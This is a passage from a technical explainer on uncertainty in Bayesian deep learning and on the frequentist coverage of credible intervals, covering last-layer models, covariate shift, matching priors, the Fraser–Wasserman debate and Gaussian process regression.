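| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

When the mean-field network with one hidden layer used its own uncertainty to choose observations, it was six times less accurate than when they were chosen at random. It kept selecting observations on the outside of the data and took none from the clusters nearest the centre. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty gave no benefit over random choice.

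### Networks with uncertainty only in the last layer

An approach that takes less computation is to train the network normally and then apply Bayesian linear regression to the features in its last hidden layer. The posterior for the last layer is exact, but it treats the learned features as fixed. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) reports that the usual training can make these models drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce.

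This is consistent with the theorem about last-layer Gaussians, which concerns the limit of infinite distance. In a gap near the data, the model can be uncertain only about functions that its features can express, and ordinary training keeps whatever features fit the observations. Lorsung proposes training several temporary output layers on the same features to fit the data but extrapolate differently from one another. The analyst then discards the temporary layers and keeps the features, which are now varied enough for the Bayesian layer to represent functions that differ away from the data.

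Because the features change during training, a network's weights can also become more uncertain while its predictions become less so. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports this in networks that predict molecular properties and have a mean-field last layer. As the share of training data used rose from 1% to 20%, the average standard deviation of the last layer's weights increased from 0.05 to 0.11, while the predictive uncertainty fell. With fixed features, known noise and an exact posterior, adding data could not increase the weights' standard deviation.

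The predictive variance is $\sum_i z_i^2 \sigma_i^2$, where $z_i$ is a learned feature and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its weight, so it can fall even when the weights become more uncertain on average. If two features both equal 1 and their weights have standard deviations of 0.05, the variance is 0.005. If the features become 1 and 0.1 and the standard deviations become 0.02 and 0.20, the average standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.11, but the variance falls to 0.0008. It falls because the network has learned to rely on the feature whose weight is well determined.

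Choi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding penalties that disrupted the alignment between features and well-determined weights, and predictive uncertainty rose. The penalties also made the predictions less accurate, so they may have affected the uncertainty in other ways. If the explanation is right, the uncertainty at an unfamiliar molecule depends on whether the molecule activates the features with poorly determined weights. In the experiments, the molecules with the most uncertain predictions tended to lie in sparse regions at the edge of the data, but the formula does not guarantee this.

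### When an accurate posterior does worse than a single network

Approximating the posterior more accurately does not always improve predictions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) discusses a network whose posterior was sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On ordinary test images, it was over five percentage points more accurate than a network with the single most probable setting of the weights, but on heavily pixelated versions of them, its accuracy was 44% and the other network's was 69%.

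In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image and have the value zero. The first-layer weights attached to those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood, and with independent priors their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise makes the corner pixels bright in a test image, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. A Gaussian prior peaks at zero, so these weights are zero in the most probable network, and that network ignores the noise.

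In a linear model, random weights with mean zero would widen the predictive distribution without shifting its mean. With a ReLU, they also shift the average output of the hidden unit. If the weight $w$ on the irrelevant pixel has a standard normal distribution and the pixel has brightness $t$, the average of $tw$ is zero, but the average of $\max(0, tw)$ is about $0.4t$. The later layers were not trained to handle this shift.

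The same problem can arise without black corners, whenever the training inputs do not vary in some direction, for instance because one pixel is always the average of its neighbours. Izmailov and colleagues found similar losses of accuracy in many other tests. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers were almost 20 percentage points less accurate with a sampled posterior than with a single setting of the weights. On foggy digits, one Bayesian version was no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. The sampling was imperfect, since each posterior came from one chain of 100 iterations, but the argument about the corner pixels holds even for an exact posterior.

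A model can lose accuracy and still report suitable uncertainty, so these figures do not prove that the probabilities were overconfident. The posterior is also correct in one sense, since the data contain no information about the weights on the corner pixels. The problem is the prior, under which a pixel that never varied in training is as likely to matter as any other. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a small variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary, and this improved accuracy on shifted images. Their prior makes the model more certain that changes in those directions are irrelevant, which is a good assumption for noise in the corners of an image but a bad one if the new variation carries information.

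### Experiments on unfamiliar inputs

Early experiments mostly tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained dropout networks on the Make3D dataset to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, then tested them on Make3D and on a separate collection of indoor scenes. The average epistemic variance rose from 2.78 on Make3D to 4.87 on the indoor scenes, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.46.

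The same network trained on a quarter of the data had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar images, higher than the network trained on all of it had on unfamiliar ones. A given variance is therefore a sign of an unfamiliar input only if it is high for that network. Kendall and Gal also did not report the errors on the indoor scenes, so we cannot tell from these results whether the variance rose enough to match them.

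*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* concludes that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but its classification results do not support this. When a network trained to label road scenes was tested on indoor scenes, its measure of epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

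In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) tested whether uncertainty rises enough away from the training data, using a problem with a known answer. They simulated a pendulum and trained networks to estimate gravitational acceleration from the pendulum's arm length, mass, maximum angle and ten noisy measurements of its period. The 90,000 training examples had arms between 0.2 and 0.8 metres long. The test examples had arms up to 1.6 metres long, with the acceleration still in the range seen in training.

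| Method | 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.8–1.2 m | 1.2–1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| Dropout with learned rates | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The figures measure how far the intervals' actual success rates are from their stated probabilities, from 0 for a perfect match to 0.5 for the worst possible. The ensemble and the variational network were as well calibrated just outside the training range as inside it. Dropout was the best method inside the range but by far the worst just outside it. Its probability of switching off a unit had fallen below one in 10,000 during training, so its repeated predictions were almost identical for any input.

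All three methods did worse when the acceleration itself went beyond the training range of 5 to 15 metres per second squared. The networks predicted values near the top of that range but never above it, and their epistemic uncertainty was far smaller than their errors. A wider spread in the inputs is relatively easy to handle if the output stays within its training range.

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network size and the amount of training data. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, using dropout and ensembles of ten networks. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty collapsed in large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be greatest. In an ensemble of larger image-recognition networks, uncertainty increased with more data until the training set reached about a thousand images.

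They then used the uncertainty to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. This worked well for large networks with plenty of data. It did worse than guessing for large networks with little data and for small networks with plenty of data, because the unfamiliar images received lower uncertainty than the familiar ones.

Theory does not require larger networks to be more uncertain, since with suitably scaled priors a very wide network approaches a Gaussian process with a fixed prior variance. But the rise in mutual information with more data conflicts with exact Bayesian inference. If the data come from the model, additional observations cannot increase mutual information on average. Ensembles and dropout only roughly approximate the posterior, and Fellaji and Pennerath do not settle what causes the collapse.

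In their 2026 review, Haußmann and colleagues fitted the same one-dimensional curve with four methods: a Gaussian process, a mean-field Bayesian network, an ordinary network with conformal prediction, and a repulsive ensemble, whose training pushes its members apart. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. Within the training range, all four methods produced similar bands, and their intervals contained new observations about as often as stated. When the test also included points outside that range, all four methods' intervals contained the observations at rates clearly different from the stated levels.

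The Gaussian process's posterior was exact in this test, so better approximation alone would not have solved the problem. Outside the range of the data, its intervals depended on a kernel that had not been tested there. One artificial curve is not enough to rank the methods, because a different curve might suit a different kernel or network.

In a second test, Haußmann and colleagues trained small networks to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points, after removing a square from the middle of the training data. On test points from the same two classes, the mean-field network and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had nearly the same average squared error in their probabilities, 0.049 and 0.047, compared with 0.063 for a single network. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo distinguished uncertainty due to overlap between the classes from uncertainty due to missing data, while the mean-field network attributed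 its uncertainty in the missing square to noise. An analyst who relied on the mean-field network's attribution would have seen no reason to collect data there.

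## Why a 95% credible interval need not cover 95% of the time

Haußmann and colleagues tested a Gaussian process with an exact posterior, and its intervals still did not have correct coverage outside the range of its data. An exact posterior guarantees correct coverage only on average over true curves drawn from the prior. For any particular true curve, coverage can be higher than the stated level or far lower.

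### Coverage averaged over the prior

Let $A(D)$ be the 95% credible interval that an analyst calculates from data $D$. If the true parameter value is $\theta$, the interval's coverage is

$$C(\theta) = \int \mathbf{1}\{\theta \in A(D)\}\, p(D \mid \theta)\, dD,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the interval contains $\theta$ and 0 if it does not. To average this over the prior, multiply by $p(\theta)$ and integrate. By Bayes' rule, $p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta) = p(\theta \mid D)\,p(D)$, so

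$$\int C(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \left[\int \mathbf{1}\{\theta \in A(D)\}\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta\right] p(D)\, dD = \int 0.95\; p(D)\, dD = 0.95.$$

The expression in square brackets is the posterior probability of the interval, which is 0.95 for every dataset by construction. Harris and Breheny (2025) give this proof in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*. It also works for predictive intervals, with the new observation in place of $\theta$ inside the indicator.

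The result is called *prior-averaged coverage*, and it requires a correct likelihood and true values that follow the prior. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes a series of studies whose true parameters come from some distribution. If the investigators use that distribution as their prior, their intervals have the right coverage across the studies. The paper calls this a fundamental property of credible intervals and says that, "surprisingly", most introductions do not emphasise it.

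An average coverage of 95% over the prior barely constrains the coverage at any one value of $\theta$. Harris and Breheny give the example of a single measurement $y$ from $N(\theta, 1)$ with an $N(0,1)$ prior on $\theta$. The 80% credible interval is $y/2 \pm 0.91$. Its coverage is 93% if $\theta=0$ but only 43% if $\theta=2$, and the average over the prior is exactly 80%.

Harris and Breheny also suggest a use for average coverage that doesn't involve imaginary studies. A regression with a hundred coefficients produces a hundred intervals, and if the true coefficients are distributed roughly like the prior, about the stated share of those intervals will contain the true coefficient. The intervals for the largest coefficients will tend to miss more often than the rest.

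### Coverage for one true line

For the line fitted to three points at −1, 0 and 1 with $N(0,1)$ priors, the posterior mean of the slope is $(y_3 - y_1)/3$, where $y_1$ and $y_3$ are the outcomes at −1 and 1. Least squares would divide by 2 instead of 3, so the prior shrinks the estimated slope by a third.

Suppose the true intercept is 0 and the true slope is $b$. At $x=3$ the line is at $3b$ but the average prediction is $2b$, which is too low by $b$. Over repeated datasets the prediction has variance $3/16 + 2$, and the noise in a new observation adds variance 1, so the prediction error is Gaussian with mean $b$ and variance 3.19. The 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{4.25} = 4.04$ on either side of the prediction, so its coverage is the probability that the error falls between −4.04 and 4.04.

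| True curve | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=3$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line with slope 0 | 96% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Line with slope 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Line with slope 3 | 96% | 89% | 72% | 62% |
| Line with slope 5 | 96% | 75% | 30% | 14% |
| $x^2$ | 93% | 94% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| Half-width of the interval | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 11.5 |

The percentages are coverage rates for a new observation. At $x=3$, they range from 98% to 30% depending on which straight line is true, although the model is correct for all of these lines and the interval always has the same width.

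Coverage averages 95% over the prior because the predictive variance of 4.25 includes the average squared bias. If slopes and intercepts follow their priors, the squared bias at $x=3$ averages 1 from the slope and 1/16 from the intercept, and adding these to 3.19 gives 4.25. The interval is wider than it needs to be when the slope is 0, because there is no bias, and too narrow when the slope is 5, because the squared bias is 25. The prior gives slopes beyond ±3 a probability of 0.27% and slopes beyond ±5 less than one in a million, so poor coverage at these slopes hardly lowers the average.

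The growing error bars do not make up for the bias on steep lines. Between $x=3$ and $x=10$ the interval becomes almost three times as wide, but for a slope of 5 the bias more than triples, from 5 to 16.7, and coverage falls from 30% to 14%. Far enough out, the noise and the intercept no longer matter, and the prediction interval contains the true value only when the credible interval for the slope contains the true slope. Coverage then levels off at 61% for a slope of 3 and 13% for a slope of 5.

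For the curve $x^2$, the fitted line is on average flat at a height of 0.5. At $x=3$ the curve is at 9, but the interval reaches only 4.04 above the prediction, so it contains a new observation in only about 0.6% of datasets. The interval there is nearly twice as wide as at $x=0$, but the error grows faster than the width, so coverage keeps falling farther out. An analyst who tested this model with new measurements at −1, 0 and 1 would find coverage of 93% to 94% and might see nothing wrong.

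### When the agreement is exact

With flat priors on the intercept and slope, the predictive variance equals the classical variance of the prediction error, and the prediction is unbiased when the truth is a straight line. Coverage is then exactly 95% whatever the true intercept and slope, but the interval is 17% wider than it was under the $N(0,1)$ priors. This guarantee doesn't hold when the truth is curved. If the true curve is $x^2$, the flat-prior interval covers 7% of new observations at $x=3$ and almost none at $x=10$.

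The simplest case in which coverage and credible probability agree exactly is a single measurement $y$ from $N(\theta, 1)$ with a flat prior on $\theta$. The 95% credible interval is $y \pm 1.96$. Its coverage is the probability that $y$ lands within 1.96 of a fixed $\theta$, while its credible probability is the probability that $\theta$ lies within 1.96 of the observed $y$. Both are 95% because $y-\theta$ has the same distribution, $N(0, 1)$, in both calculations.

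The argument works for any *location model*, in which the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, cites Dennis Lindley's 1958 proof that, for a single parameter, Bayesian and confidence intervals agree at every level only in a location model or a model that a change of scale turns into one. The noise standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution can be treated this way, since $\log\sigma$ shifts the logarithm of the errors, and a prior that is flat in $\log\sigma$ gives exact coverage. This prior is not uniform in $\sigma$ itself, so Harris and Breheny's statement that any non-uniform prior must give intervals that cover too often at some values and too rarely at others needs qualifying.

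### What a large sample guarantees

For most other models the agreement is approximate and improves with more data. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* states the conditions. Near its peak $\hat\theta$, the log likelihood of $n$ independent observations is approximately a parabola,

$$\log p(D \mid \theta) \approx \text{const} - \frac{n I}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^2,$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information, the average curvature that one observation contributes. The curvature grows with $n$ and the log prior stays the same, so the posterior approaches a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and variance $1/(nI)$. Over repeated datasets, $\hat\theta$ itself varies around the true value with the same variance, $1/(nI)$. This is the location model again, and credible intervals become approximate confidence intervals.

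The theorem requires a model that includes the truth, a fixed and finite number of parameters, and a smooth likelihood with positive information about each parameter. The true value must not lie on the edge of the allowed range, and the prior density must be continuous and positive around that value. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) concludes that, under these conditions, analysts can reinterpret credible sets as efficient confidence sets. This conclusion can fail for unknown functions, which have infinitely many parameters.

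In the three-point example with a true slope of 5, the interval for the line itself at $x=3$ has 16% coverage with one measurement at each point, 82% with ten at each, and 94% with a hundred at each. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient amount of data, because that depends on the unknown truth. If the slope is 50, a hundred measurements at each point give only 7% coverage. For any sample size, there are slopes at which this prior gives almost no coverage.

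When the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on the best approximation within it, as with the line fitted to $x^2$. Even that approximation may not fall inside the 95% interval 95% of the time, because the interval can have the wrong width. The posterior variance approaches $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ is the curvature of the expected log likelihood. The estimate varies over repeated datasets with variance $V^{-1} W V^{-1}/n$, where $W$ is the variance of the slope of the log likelihood for one observation. The two variances are equal when the model is correct, because then $W = V$, but they can differ when it is wrong.

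Suppose an analyst estimates a mean assuming a noise variance of 1, but the real noise variance is 4. Then $V=1$ and $W=4$, so the estimate's standard deviation is twice what the posterior implies. The 95% interval covers the mean 67% of the time, however many observations there are. If the real noise variance were 0.25, coverage would be 99.99%. *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016) describes such credible sets as correctly centred but not necessarily of the correct width, and *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes a replacement for the usual posterior, motivated by the same problem.

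### Priors chosen for their coverage

An analyst with little prior knowledge can use a *probability matching prior*, which is chosen so that credible intervals have good coverage. The usual definition concerns one-sided bounds, which are a harder test than two-sided intervals because in a two-sided interval excess coverage at one end can make up for a shortfall at the other. *Objective Priors* (2011) calls a prior first-order matching if the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size, and second-order matching if it shrinks as $1/n^{3/2}$. With an ordinary smooth prior, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

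For a model with one parameter, the only first-order matching prior is *Jeffreys' prior*, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a proportion $\pi$ it is a Beta(½, ½) distribution. At a true proportion of 5%, the intervals of the museum analyst who had seen ten artists and used a Beta(4, 6) prior had zero coverage. Jeffreys' prior raises the coverage to 99%.

Intervals for a proportion still cannot have exact coverage, because a count can take only a few values and coverage jumps as the true proportion changes. Bayarri and Berger (2003), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, examine a slightly modified Jeffreys interval for 50 observations. Its coverage falls to 88.4% at a proportion of 0.049, but its average coverage over nearby proportions is close to 95% everywhere. Under a strict reading of the definition, this would be an 88.4% procedure.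 Bayarri and Berger think it deserves the 95% label, since nobody applies a method only to problems in which the true proportion is 0.049.

In a more impressive example, Bayarri and Berger estimated the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. This probability depends on three proportions, each estimated from 20 people. They put Jeffreys' prior on each proportion and simulated the posterior. For three sets of true values, the 95% interval had coverage of 94.4%, 95.3% and 94.8%. A standard method based on log odds had coverage of 96.9%, 99.8% and 95.6%, and its intervals were longer on average.

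With several parameters, the matching prior generally depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate. In Fraser's example, a point in the plane is measured with unit noise in each coordinate, and the analyst wants to estimate its distance from the origin. The problem grows with the number of coordinates. If 100 unknown means are each measured once with unit noise and given flat priors, the 95% interval for each mean has exactly 95% coverage. But if the squares of the true means add up to 100, the 95% interval for that sum almost never contains the true value. Noise raises the sum of the squared measurements to about 200, and the posterior's own spread adds another 100, giving an estimate of about 300 with a standard deviation of about 32.

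A flat prior on 100 means gives vastly more weight to large values of the sum of their squares than to small ones. A prior that let the data determine how widely the means are spread would do much better for this sum, but it would no longer give exact coverage for each mean.

Sweeting (2008) notes in *On predictive probability matching priors* that the prior that makes a predictive interval's coverage match its stated probability may depend on that probability, so a prior that suits 95% intervals may not suit 80% ones. A prior that changes with the level cannot represent anyone's beliefs about the parameter, because those beliefs do not depend on the choice of interval.

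### Do Bayesians owe an account of coverage?

Fraser thinks that credible intervals should cover the true value as often as they state. His sharpest example is a quantity $\theta$ that cannot be negative, such as the rate of a new particle signal, measured once with unit noise. With a flat prior on $\theta \ge 0$, the posterior puts all its probability above zero, so any lower bound calculated from it is also above zero and is always wrong when $\theta$ is exactly 0. The coverage of a nominal 90% lower bound is 0% at $\theta=0$, 33% at 0.1, 84% at 0.5 and 89% at 1. Fraser concludes that it is "misrepresentation" to call a number a probability when it can fail even as approximate confidence.

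How poor the coverage is depends on the kind of interval. *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means* (2008) studies the shortest 90% credible interval in the same problem, which includes zero when the measurement is low. Its coverage exceeds 90% for $\theta$ up to about 1 and falls below 90% at some larger values, for example to 88% at $\theta=2$. Fraser's zero coverage is a real failure of the lower bound, but a physicist who reported the shortest interval would avoid it.

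Fraser mainly objects to default priors, which analysts adopt for convenience. He does not object to using the parameter's distribution when a known random source produced it. His objection matters because priors that all look uninformative can give very different coverage. A physics note, *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, calculates 90% upper limits for the rate $s$ of a process on top of a known background. A flat prior gave more than 90% coverage throughout the range studied. With a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, the minimum coverage was about 87%. A prior proportional to $1/s$ puts all the posterior probability at zero, so coverage is zero for every positive rate.

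Robert (2011), in a discussion of Fraser's paper, rejects coverage as the standard for credible intervals. In his view, a credible interval is correct if it follows from the posterior, and it isn't meant to achieve a given frequency over unobserved datasets. He regards the exact agreement in location models as a coincidence. He is "quite happy" with the posterior in the bounded example because it accounts for the fact that $\theta$ cannot be negative. He adds that the two approaches usually differ little, with errors of order between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$.

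Wasserman (2011) agrees with Fraser in *Frasian Inference*. One of his examples has two observations from $N(5,1)$ and an $N(0,1)$ prior on the mean. The 95% predictive interval is short and centred too close to the prior mean, so its coverage is only 71%. Because the noise variance is fixed, the conflict between the prior and the data does not widen the interval.

Bayesians reply that a procedure with correct coverage can still give absurd answers. In Fraser's bounded problem, suppose the measurement is −2.5. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from −4.46 to −0.54, which contains no possible value of $\theta$. The coverage is still correct, because a 95% procedure can miss 5% of the time, and this is clearly one of the misses. The flat-prior posterior gives an interval from 0 to 0.92, which an analyst can at least use. The lost submersible is a milder case of the same problem, since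 a valid 50% procedure was sometimes certain to be right.

In *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, Wasserman (2006) had already replied that such cases show coverage is a weak requirement, and that statisticians should demand more of an interval instead of dropping coverage. He notes that Bayesians have the same problem, since an analyst can follow every rule of subjective probability and still produce an unacceptable answer. This is a good answer to the empty interval, but it doesn't settle how to choose among the procedures with correct coverage. Bayarri and Berger argue that starting from a posterior is the easiest way to get intervals that also make sense for the observed data.

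### Wald's theorem

Another argument for Bayesian methods uses a frequentist criterion. Abraham Wald studied rules for turning data into decisions and judged each by its *risk*, the average loss over repeated datasets for a given true value. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has risk that is at least as low for every true value and lower for at least one. Wald proved that under fairly weak conditions every admissible rule is a Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules.

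For a single measurement $y$ from $N(\theta,1)$ and squared-error loss, the estimate $1.5y$ has risk $2.25 + \theta^2/4$, while the estimate $y$ has risk 1 for every $\theta$, so $y$ dominates $1.5y$. The Bayesian estimate under an $N(0,1)$ prior is $y/2$, which has risk $1/4 + \theta^2/4$. This is below 1 when $\theta$ is within about 1.7 of zero and above 1 when $\theta$ is farther away, so neither $y$ nor $y/2$ dominates the other. The estimate $y$ is the limit of Bayesian estimates as the prior becomes flat.

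The theorem gives a frequentist a reason to look for good procedures among Bayesian ones, but it does not show that any particular prior is good. For example, the rule "always estimate 7" is admissible, because no other rule has zero risk at $\theta=7$, and it is the Bayesian estimate for someone certain that $\theta=7$. Admissibility and coverage can even conflict. Bayarri and Berger recall Charles Stein's result that with three or more normal means, the estimate from a flat prior is inadmissible for total squared error. The same prior still gives each mean an interval with exact coverage.

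### Coherence without coverage

Wasserman's 2006 paper opens with a short play. Professor Pennypacker, a ruined physicist, tracks down van Nostrand, the Bayesian statistician who analysed his data for years. Later measurements have revealed the true values, and only 3% of van Nostrand's thousands of 95% intervals contained them. Van Nostrand replies, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage!" Wasserman writes that, for a series of unrelated problems, he would rather have analyses that ignore subjective input and have good coverage than subjective analyses with poor coverage.

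Van Nostrand's defence is weaker than it sounds. He made no promise about any single true value, but his own probabilities implied, by the theorem on prior-averaged coverage, that about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If he regarded 1,000 of the problems as independent, he should have expected 950 successes, with a standard deviation of about 7. Thirty successes would be overwhelming evidence, by his own standards, that his priors or his models were wrong. A theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid extends this reasoning to sequences of forecasts.

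Bayarri and Berger propose a principle that they think both Bayesians and frequentists should accept, that in repeated practical use a method's average accuracy should be no lower than its average reported accuracy. They credit Neyman with the view that the relevant repetitions are different real problems, each with its own true value. A Bayesian whose 90% intervals were right only 70% of the time would have to conclude that something was "seriously wrong". In the three-point example at $x=3$, coverage over a long series of problems is 95% if the slopes have a standard deviation of 1, matching the prior. It is 75% if their standard deviation is 3, and 97% if it is 0.5.

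In his *Rejoinder* (2011), Fraser imagines an oracle who can see all the true values in such a series. The oracle would find that confidence intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, and that credible intervals do so only if the prior happened to match the pattern of true values. Fraser calls this "a poor trade-off". For the straight lines, he is right that only confidence intervals carry the guarantee, but a Bayesian with a good prior gets shorter intervals in return. The oracle's finding about confidence intervals also assumes a correct likelihood, so both kinds of interval fail when the true curve is $x^2$.

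A 2009 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, took up the same dispute. A user called Cyan had pointed out that Bayesian updating does not ensure calibration at every true value. In the comments, one reader imagined a billion scientists repeating the physicist Jean Perrin's experiment to estimate Avogadro's number. Of their 90% confidence intervals, 90% would contain the number, but if they used credible intervals, the proportion would depend on their priors. If they all shared the same bad prior, most of their intervals would miss the number. Averaging coverage over a prior doesn't solve this, because Avogadro's number has only one value.

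A second post, *Bayesian Flame*, took the frequentist side, and a commenter asked for a case in which Bayesians fail by their own standards. One reply was that a Bayesian always predicts that she is perfectly calibrated, even though she knows theorems proving that she isn't. Another commenter objected that if she knows she will score lower than she expects, she should expect a lower score, and that she will be calibrated if the true values follow her prior.

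Cyan's counterexample was Fraser's bounded problem, with many positive quantities and a flat prior for each. He claimed that intervals from zero up to the posterior's 90% point would contain the true value less than 90% of the time, whatever that value was. In fact, those intervals contain it more than 90% of the time (about 99% if $\theta=1$), while the intervals from the 10% point upwards contain it less than 90% of the time. The corrected example still supports his point, because a Bayesian who reports the 10% points as lower bounds can know in advance that fewer than 90% of them will be right.

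This is possible only because the prior is improper. A flat prior on an unlimited range has infinite total probability, so no true values can be drawn from it and the theorem on average coverage does not apply. With a proper prior, coverage averages exactly 90% over the prior, so it cannot be below 90% at every true value. Cyan concluded from Wald's theorem and the limits of matching priors that perfect calibration is impossible in general for a rational agent. That is correct if calibration means having the stated coverage at every possible true value. If it means being right at the stated rate over the problems the agent actually meets, it is possible but requires a prior that fits those problems.

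## What is known about coverage in Gaussian process regression

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply to Gaussian process regression, because the unknown is a whole curve. However much data the analyst collects, the estimate of the curve's finest detail still depends on the prior. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) cites findings by Cox (1993) and Freedman (1999) of inadequate coverage even in "arguably the simplest nonparametric model".

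### Bias that more data need not remove

That model describes a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. The unknowns are the waves' coefficients $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, and the analyst observes each of them with noise:

$$Y_i = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} Z_i,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables and $n$ plays the part of the sample size. Statisticians call this the Gaussian white noise model. It is an idealised form of regression in which the analyst sees the whole curve through noise.

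Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, give the coefficients independent priors, $\theta_i \sim N(0, i^{-1-2\alpha})$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the high frequencies weaker and the curve smoother. The posterior for each coefficient is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean } \frac{n}{n + i^{1+2\alpha}}\,Y_i \quad \text{and variance } \frac{1}{n + i^{1+2\alpha}}.$$

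At low frequencies, where $n$ is much larger than $i^{1+2\alpha}$, the data determine the $i$-th coefficient. At high frequencies the posterior is almost the same as the prior, with a mean close to zero. The change happens around $i = n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$. If $\alpha=1$, this is the 10th coefficient when $n$ is 1,000 and the 100th when $n$ is a million. More data move the change to higher frequencies, but infinitely many coefficients remain beyond it for any $n$.

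Shrinking those coefficients towards zero biases the estimated curve. The table shows the ratio of the squared bias, summed over all coefficients, to the total posterior variance for a prior with $\alpha=1$.

| True curve | Size of coefficient $i$ | $n$ = 1,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rougher than the prior | $i^{-1}$ | 7 | 67 |
| As smooth as the prior | $i^{-1.5}$ | 0.35 | 0.33 |
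| Smoother than the prior | $i^{-2.5}$ | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

For the rough curve, both the bias and the posterior spread shrink as $n$ grows, but the spread shrinks faster. The ratio of bias to spread therefore keeps growing, and the coverage of the posterior's credible sets tends to zero. When the prior matches the curve's smoothness, the ratio settles at one third. In a model with a few parameters, the prior's bias shrinks as $1/n$ and the posterior standard deviation as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio always goes to zero.

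A prior that is smoother than the truth *oversmooths*, and a rougher one *undersmooths*. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that slight undersmoothing gives good coverage in this model while keeping the credible sets close to the smallest possible size.

### When the prior is rougher than the truth

*Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2017) proves a more precise result for regression itself, assuming a known noise variance and inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its main example is the Matérn family of kernels, whose smoothness is adjustable. If the prior is rougher than the true curve, the coverage of the interval at any input between 0 and 1 converges to a value above the stated level but below 100%. For a 95% interval, the limit is 97.6% if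 the prior has smoothness 2 and 96.9% if it has smoothness 3.

The intervals cover too often because, as in the example of the line fitted to three points, the posterior variance includes the squared bias averaged over the prior. When the truth is smoother than the prior, the actual bias is negligible and this allowance makes the interval too wide. If the prior variances of the coefficients fall as $i^{-2\alpha}$, which is how Yang and colleagues define smoothness $\alpha$, the posterior variance is too large by a factor of

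$$\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha=2$ the factor is 4/3, which makes the interval 15% wider than necessary. It extends 2.26 standard deviations of the estimate on either side instead of 1.96, and a normal variable falls within that range 97.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues describe such intervals as moderately conservative, but how conservative they are depends on the prior. As $\alpha$ approaches 1/2, the factor grows without limit. At $\alpha=0.6$ it is 6, so the interval is 2.4 times as wide as necessary and almost always contains the true value.

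If the prior is exactly as smooth as the true curve, coverage can approach anything between 0 and 100% as observations accumulate, depending on the curve. If the prior is smoother than the true curve, coverage tends to zero for some curves. Yang and colleagues simulated data from a curve of smoothness about 0.7. With a prior of smoothness 0.65, the 90% band contained the whole curve in 94% of datasets with 200 observations and 99% of those with 2,000. With a prior of smoothness 1.7, the band missed part of the curve in all 1,000 datasets at every sample size.

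The theorem applies to a prior whose variance shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$ for smoothness 2. Yang and colleagues use this scaling to get the best rate of convergence. An analyst who keeps the same prior as $n$ grows is therefore not following the theorem's procedure.

### Letting the data choose the length-scale

Szabó and colleagues object to choosing a rough prior because it makes the estimated curve less accurate, and because an analyst who doesn't know the true smoothness cannot tell which priors are rough enough. In practice, most analysts use the marginal likelihood to choose the kernel's parameters.

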